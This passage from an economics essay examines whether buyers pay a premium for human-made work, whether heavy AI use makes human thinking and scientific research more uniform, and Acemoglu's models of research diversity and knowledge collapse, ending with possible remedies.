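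The researchers told some customers who had designed each game, but not others. Across the studies, the AI's lead was 6.8 cents among customers who didn't know and 6.0 cents among those who did. That 0.8-cent gap has a margin of error of about 6 cents, based on the researchers' p-value of 0.79, so they could have missed a preference for human design nearly as large as the AI's lead. Telling customers that their money would go to the human designer made no difference. But the customers knew that the human designers had worked with an AI, and they never met those designers. Hand-made goods from someone the buyer knows might fare better, as Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge.

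People's stated preference for human work is stronger than their spending suggests. In a survey for *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work, but they didn't actually have to pay. Abel and Johnson (2025) ran a test with real stakes in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, giving 654 people the start of a short story labelled as written by either a person or an AI. Readers rated the story lower when it was labelled as AI-written, but they were willing to put in as much money and effort to finish reading it.

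*Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reviews many experiments on visual art that show the same pattern. Viewers like a painting less, and find it less beautiful and less valuable, when they believe an AI made it, even if they say they can't tell AI paintings from human ones.

Chen and colleagues also studied what happens without labels, using an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether a person or an AI had made each of 50 pictures. People judged their own favourite human-made 76.6% of the time, while other people judged the same pictures human-made only 54.6% of the time. The gap was similar whether a person or an AI had made the favourite. Even among those who most disliked AI art, 47% chose an AI-made favourite. The respondents were volunteer readers of a blog, and it is unclear from the data whether they liked a picture because they thought a person had made it or the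 reverse. A preference for human work earns artists nothing if buyers assume that people made the AI pictures they like, so the premium depends on labels that buyers can trust.

### Human presence as the scarce good

Imas argues that a preference for human work could support a large part of the economy. As AI makes goods cheaper, people's incomes will buy more, and they will spend more on things whose value depends on the person who provides them. He calls this the *relational sector*, which includes teaching, nursing, therapy, hospitality and crafts. By his count, nearly 50 million Americans already work in these fields. He points to Starbucks, which tried to run its cafés with more automation and fewer workers, decided this was a mistake, and began hiring more baristas.

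The economist Tyler Cowen (2026), in *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, expects physical presence and charisma to matter more, and says he makes about 2.5 times as many in-person appearances as he did before GPT-4. Fortune's *AI doesn't end scarcity, it relocates it* (2026) reports that a record 159 million people went to shows run by the concert company Live Nation in 2025, and that the company's revenue passed $25 billion.

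But that revenue is only about 0.02% of the world's output. The economist Philip Trammell evidently wrote a reply to Imas's essay, noting that the rich have spent more than the poor on human services since the Dark Ages. People are now hundreds of times richer, yet the share of spending on human performers is still close to zero. He thinks this is because inventors kept creating new things to buy. AI will speed up invention, so he doubts that anyone can predict future spending from what billionaires buy now. Imas answers part of this by claiming only that the relational sector will stay substantial, and that it includes much more than performers.

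The size of the premium also matters. Suppose buyers pay 40% more for a hand-made chair than for an identical machine-made one. If the machine-made chair costs $200, the carpenter can charge $280, and after $40 for wood she earns $24 an hour for ten hours' work. If automation lowers the price of the machine-made chair to $60, she can charge only $84 and earns $4.40 an hour. She could then make a living from hand-made chairs only if buyers were willing to pay a much larger percentage premium as they grew richer.

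Competition among people would reduce the premium further, because eight billion people share the qualification of being human. The blogger Gijs points out in *A serious consideration of what a post AGI economy and labor market might look like* that someone who lost a job to robots could open a bakery, but demand for artisanal bread is limited, so many new bakers would drive the price down.

### Different minds or merely human ones

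A buyer who prefers people to machines could be paying for any of three things.

| What the buyer wants | Example | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Any person | A friendly barista | Almost anyone |
| One particular person | A singer performing her own songs | Only that person |
| A judgement that AI would not have made | A second opinion on a scan | People whose errors differ from AI's |

Most of the evidence for a human premium concerns the first row. Labels in these experiments usually say that a person made something, but not which person or how that person thinks. A café that pays more for baristas because they are human has no reason to prefer unusual ones.

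Individual differences do have value in the second row, but AI can take some of it. *Generative AI and Artists* (2024) reports that naming an artist in the prompt for an AI image makes people like the result more and pay more for products that carry it, so the artist's style has value even when the artist is absent. A live concert is harder to imitate, but it rewards fame more than independent thought, and one star can draw a stadium audience that would otherwise be split among many lesser singers in bars.

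The games experiment is discouraging for the third row. Conlon and Schwardmann compared games by hundreds of different designers with games by one model given much the same prompt each time. They found no small group of brilliant games that only the designers produced, even among the highest-priced games. They caution that the result may not extend to books, music or scientific research, where a few exceptional works matter most.

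Customers who prefer human work can even overlook a lack of independent judgement. If a customer pays extra for a safety report because a person signed it, she can't tell from the signature whether that person would catch the AI's mistakes. She would need the reviewer's record on cases the AI got wrong.

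## Whether human diversity would survive heavy use of AI

The doctors and engineers whom a country keeps in case its AI systems fail would probably use AI in their daily work, and they could pick up its mistakes. If a person's typical error is twice the AI's, combining their estimates gives a variance about 9% lower than the AI's alone when their errors correlate at 0.2, and no lower when they correlate at 0.5. If years of working with the AI raised the correlation from 0.2 to 0.35, the reduction would shrink to 2.5%. Those years might also make the person more accurate, and if her typical error were only 1.5 times the AI's, the reduction would still be 3.6% at a correlation of 0.5.

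Nobody seems to have tracked these correlations over years of AI use. Researchers have mostly studied the related question of whether AI makes people's work more alike.

### Better stories that resemble each other

In a 2024 experiment, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked about 300 people to write an eight-sentence story. Some wrote unaided, some could ask GPT-4 for one idea, and the rest could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories. Stories by writers who could get five ideas scored about 8% higher for novelty than unaided ones, and the least creative writers gained the most. But stories by writers who could get one idea were about 11% more similar to one another than the unaided stories were.

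Later reviews found the same pattern, but their estimates of its size differ. Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, pooled 28 studies with 8,214 participants. People working with AI were 0.27 standard deviations more creative than people without it, but their ideas were 0.86 standard deviations less diverse. De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, pooled 61 measurements from 19 studies and found a much smaller loss of variety. *Generative AI makes creative output more homogeneous* (2026), a conference paper on the same 19 studies, puts the loss at 0.33 standard deviations. If similarity follows a bell curve, the average AI-assisted result would score higher on similarity than about 63% of unassisted ones.

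De Rooij and Biskjaer found that AI's tendency to make creative work more uniform was stronger when the task limited the subject than when people could answer almost anything. Companies mostly set tasks with a limited subject, such as finding a new use for a particular factory. According to PsyPost's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, the effect also appeared outside the laboratory, and the researchers compared it to *fixation*, the tendency of people who have seen an example to keep returning to it.

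For a reserve of experts, it matters most whether the narrowing continues after people stop using AI, because the reserve is intact if the narrowing stops when they do. De Rooij and Biskjaer report that it may persist, but the evidence comes from only some of the studies.

### The range of topics in science

Scientists who use AI seem to benefit individually while science as a whole narrows. Hao, Xu, Li and Evans analyzed 41.3 million natural science papers in a study published in *Nature* in January 2026. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI use was associated with a 4.6% smaller range of topics and 22% less engagement between scientists.

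Most of that AI was software for analysing data, and the comparison doesn't prove that it caused the narrowing. AI works best where there is plenty of data, so scientists may have moved towards topics with good data and left the others. If so, sharing data on neglected topics might reverse the narrowing.

Chatbots may add to the effect. 刘 describes a study of more than 400,000 scientific articles in which authors published more after ChatGPT's release, and their articles became more alike in content and style. A before-and-after comparison can't separate ChatGPT's effect from that of other changes in those years.

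### Similar wording and similar thinking

If a thousand people ask the same program to polish their letters of complaint, the letters will sound alike but still make different complaints. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Zhivar Sourati and colleagues studied more than 880,000 texts and found that language models made writing styles more similar without changing the overall meaning. The loss of stylistic variety matters to researchers who use style as a clue to someone's background or mental health, but it wouldn't make a doctor's second opinion less independent.

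Other experiments suggest that AI can change opinions too. In one that 刘 describes, researchers secretly instructed an AI writing assistant to favour or oppose social media. The assistant influenced what people wrote, and a survey weeks later found lasting effects on their views of social media and even of the death penalty. Such influence would make people more alike only if most of them used assistants with the same leanings. Assistants with opposite leanings could push their users apart.

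*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) argues that AI differs from earlier tools, which mostly affected particular tasks, because it affects language, viewpoints and reasoning at once. Developers also use models' output to train later models, so any narrowing could compound. The paper appeared in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in March 2026. Grimmett, in *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, describes it as an opinion paper, so it gives a reason to look for the effect but doesn't measure it.

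A more direct test would use questions that several AI models get wrong in the same way. Without letting anyone use AI, researchers could ask these questions of heavy AI users and of similar people who rarely use it, then compare how often each group gives the models' wrong answer. If heavy users gave it more often, they would be losing the kind of difference from AI that makes people useful for checking its work.

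### Signs that people resist or adapt

People sometimes avoid AI's habits once they notice them. In 2025 Mingmeng Geng and Roberto Trotta reported that "delve" became rarer in preprint abstracts soon after people identified it as a word ChatGPT overuses, while less conspicuous examples such as "significant" kept spreading. So people can restore some variety in wording, but only where they notice the sameness, and a shared mistake is harder to notice than an unusual word.

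Go provides better evidence about thinking. Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021. After AlphaGo's victories in 2016, the players made better moves and more moves that nobody had played before in the same position. AI seems to have freed them from some traditional ideas. But playing new moves doesn't mean that players became more different from one another. If every professional learned the same new opening from the same program, they would play more new moves while their games became more alike.

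*The Variance Paradox* (Ghafouri, 2025) proposes that AI use could reduce the variety of ideas at first and then help it recover. AI puts specialists' ideas into a common form, which makes them easier to combine. For example, a team working on Alzheimer's disease might notice that an AI-designed compound shares a feature with a cancer drug. Variety would recover as people made new combinations, but only if they treated AI's answers as raw material rather than finished work. Ghafouri offers this as a framework to test and has no data showing the recovery.

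The anthropologist Alberto Acerbi, whom 刘 cites, also takes a long view, noting that globalisation has reduced the number of languages but new small-scale cultures keep appearing. This is a good reason to doubt that everyone will end up the same. It's less reassuring about the loss of particular skills, since a new musical style doesn't replace a lost way of diagnosing disease.

### Why too few people would choose to differ

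Even people who knew that AI was reducing variety would often have no reason to stop using it. Suppose ten companies are looking for a treatment for the same disease, each in a country where it has no competitors. Their AI systems all recommend approach A, which has a 30% chance of working. Each company could instead try an approach of its own, with an independent 20% chance. If all ten choose A, the chance that anyone finds a treatment is 30%, compared with 89% if each tries its own. But a single company that switched would raise the overall chance only to 44%, and would cut its own from 30% to 20%.

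Competition can reverse this. If the ten companies compete for one prize, split equally among those that succeed, a company that follows the other nine can expect 3% of the prize, while one that tries its own approach can expect 14.6%. Markets therefore supply variety where the person who is different gains from it, but undersupply it where the benefit goes to others, as when hospitals buy the most accurate model and leave other hospitals without a useful second opinion. Kleinberg and Raghavan's hiring firms lose from sharing an algorithm for a related reason.

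### Research on technologies that nobody uses yet

Patents reward invention, but they may still leave promising research undone. In *Diversity and Technological Progress* (2012), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu asks why car makers spent so long improving petrol engines when they expected a market for alternatives. Someone who improves the electric car before people want one earns nothing at first. By the time people do want one, a rival will probably have improved on that work without having to pay for it.

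His simplest example has two periods. A scientist divides her time between a current technology and an alternative. Only the current one sells in the first period. Before the second, buyers switch to the alternative with probability p, and rivals improve on her work with probability v, after which she earns nothing from it. Leaving out a common factor, a successful improvement is worth this much to her:

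current technology: 1 + (1 − p)(1 − v)

alternative: p(1 − v)

If p and v are both one half, the current technology is worth 1.25 to her and the alternative 0.25. Society also benefits when rivals build on her work. If each improvement raises quality by 20%, the current technology is worth 1.55 to society and the alternative 0.55. The alternative is then worth about a third as much as the current technology to society, compared with a fifth to her.

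The table assumes that her chance of success with each technology is the square root of the share of time she spends on it.

| Chance that rivals improve on her work | Time she gives the alternative | Time that would be best for society |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 4% | 11% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 12% |
| 100% | 0 | 12% |

If AI speeds up research, rivals will overtake each discovery sooner, which moves the scientist down the table.

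In Acemoglu's full model, this neglect harms growth only if buyers switch to alternatives often enough. Suppose scientists improve each product by an average of 10% a year if they all work on its current version. Alternatives are twice as easy to improve, but if nobody works on them, they lag ten improvements behind, at 39% of the current version's quality. If buyers of one product in eight switch each year, the economy gains 10% from improvements and loses 7.7% from the switches, so it grows by 2.3%. If 40% of scientists worked on alternatives, the gain from improvements would fall to 6%, but the loss from switches would fall to 2.4%, so growth would rise to 3.6%. If buyers of only one product in twenty switched each year, moving those scientists would cut growth from 6.9% to 5%.

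In the model, the market can leave all scientists on current versions even when society would benefit from moving some to an alternative. Differences among researchers partly correct this, because some are unusually good at working on the alternative, some are more optimistic that buyers will switch to it, and some enjoy the work. Acemoglu proves that growth rises when these differences increase just enough to move a few scientists, but a very large increase could move too many. He adds that a company would want to stop employees from following such tastes, which is an argument for universities.

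A company that runs a thousand AI researchers could assign some of them to alternatives, so the correction doesn't require people. But the company has the same incentives as the scientist in the table, whereas people differ in beliefs and tastes without anyone paying for it.

Kortum (2012), in *Comment on "Diversity and Technological Progress"*, doubts that more research on an alternative discourages newcomers, as it does in Acemoglu's model, where rivals overtake each discovery sooner. Kortum suspects that it attracts them, since researchers learn from one another. Better electric cars, for example, needed better batteries, which required a large group of talented people working on them. If Kortum is right, a few scattered eccentrics would achieve little, and a society that wants variety should support whole groups. He concedes that this is speculative.

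### When AI replaces learning

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, study a more basic loss, in which people stop producing the knowledge that everyone shares. Their model rests on four assumptions:

- A good decision needs general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case. The second is useless without the first.
- People acquire both by the same effort. A programmer who works out a rare fault repairs her own system and also learns something that would help others.
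- She benefits from the repair but gets almost nothing for adding to general knowledge, so she ignores that benefit when deciding how hard to work.
- AI gives advice only about the particular case.

Better AI advice therefore makes effort less worthwhile. Each person who makes less effort is better off, but shared knowledge grows more slowly. Knowledge of particular cases is worth less when general knowledge is poor, so the next generation has even less reason to learn.

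General knowledge also goes out of date. The model measures the stock of it by the precision of the community's best estimate, which changes like this:

next stock = 1 / (drift + 1 / (stock + new learning))

Drift is how much the world changes between generations. If drift is 0.25 and nobody learns anything, a stock of knowledge that starts at 4 falls to 2, then 1.33, then 1 over three generations. If each generation's learning adds 2, the stock settles at 2.

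A community's stock of knowledge can collapse to zero if the effort people put into learning responds strongly enough to its reward. The threshold is an elasticity of 4, at which a 10% cut in the reward cuts effort by about a third. Above the threshold, a community ends up with either a high stock or none, depending on how much it starts with. More accurate AI raises the starting stock needed to avoid collapse, and past a certain accuracy every such community collapses. Below the threshold, the stock does not fall to zero, but more accurate AI still reduces it. In both cases, long-run welfare eventually falls as AI becomes more accurate, though it may rise at first.

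*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that nobody has measured this elasticity, which must be very high for a trap to occur. Estimates of how much people's working hours respond to pay are usually below 1, though learning may be different. The paper also objects to the assumption that AI can't produce general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues relax this assumption in an extension where AI makes some discoveries itself, as it can in mathematics, where a program can check a proof. The stock of general knowledge then never reaches zero, but more accurate advice still lowers it.

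Robbins points out in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that everyone in the model is identical and that generations never overlap. This matters for the case for diversity because people who keep learning whatever the reward would add a constant amount to the equation, as AI's own discoveries do in the extension. With a drift of 0.25, learning of 0.1 per generation, one twentieth of the original amount, would hold the stock at 0.58, nearly 30% of its original level, even if everyone else stopped learning. A fairly small number of devoted people could therefore prevent a complete collapse, but not a large decline.

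The evidence only partly supports the model's mechanism. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* cites a 25% fall in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute the site's decline to people asking AI instead. This supports the claim that AI reduces contributions to public knowledge, but programmers may still learn from the answers AI gives them in private.

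### What might preserve the differences

Under the policy that Acemoglu and colleagues derive from their model, a regulator would block AI's case-specific advice until general knowledge recovered, then allow it with a permanent limit on its accuracy. The MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, notes that other ways of reducing people's reliance on AI may also work. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* describes the policy as politically infeasible, and the policy would be hard to defend to a patient whose doctor received deliberately worse advice. Both papers favour pooling human knowledge more effectively, which raises welfare at every level of AI accuracy in Acemoglu and colleagues' model.

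However, some ways of pooling can do harm. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, compares one AI system that gathers everybody's beliefs with several that each learn from a particular community or subject. The specialised systems reliably improve what people learn, and replacing them with a single system makes learning worse on at least one question. A health service would therefore do better to pool its doctors' experience in several specialised systems than in one.

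*Training without AI.* Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different help with mathematics practice. Students given an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than those who never had one, but 17% lower on a later exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the loss, so schools may not need to ban AI. Experienced professionals can lose skill too. In a 2025 study of four Polish clinics, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28% of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced AI and in 22% afterwards, though the study didn't assign doctors at random. Both studies measured skill, and training that keeps everyone skilled in the same way would preserve little diversity.

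*Judging before seeing AI's answer.* In a 2022 experiment by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who had to record a provisional opinion first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. Recording an opinion first preserves independence, but also mistakes that the AI would have corrected. Having a rule combine the two opinions, as Berger and colleagues did, avoids relying on people to change their minds, which they are reluctant to do. In creative work, writing down their own ideas first might also make people less fixated on the AI's, though it would take a few minutes.

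*Funding unpopular research.* In 2011, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared accomplished American biologists who had long-term funding from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which tolerates early failure, with others who had shorter government grants. The Howard Hughes group produced more papers that were highly cited, more that hardly anyone cited, and more work on new topics. The institute chose its scientists, so some of the difference may come from the people rather than the funding. Neural networks show what such funding can achieve. They were out of fashion in 2004, when the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research began to support a small group led by Geoffrey Hinton. As Kortum would recommend, it supported a group rather than a lone researcher. However, this is one success, and nobody keeps a comparable list of the unpopular ideas that failed.

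If people think alike because they use similar AI, developers could make the AI more varied. 刘 describes DARLING, a 2025 method that adds a reward for varied answers during training. In another approach, a model first identifies the kind of task and then chooses a prompt that encourages variety, for example by asking for several ways to solve an algebra problem. Both methods vary the answers of a single model, which helps only if users read more than the first answer. Separately trained models would add more variety, but a single hospital or writer has little reason to pay for one. The most likely buyer is an organisation that bears the losses of many users at once, such as a national health service or an insurer.
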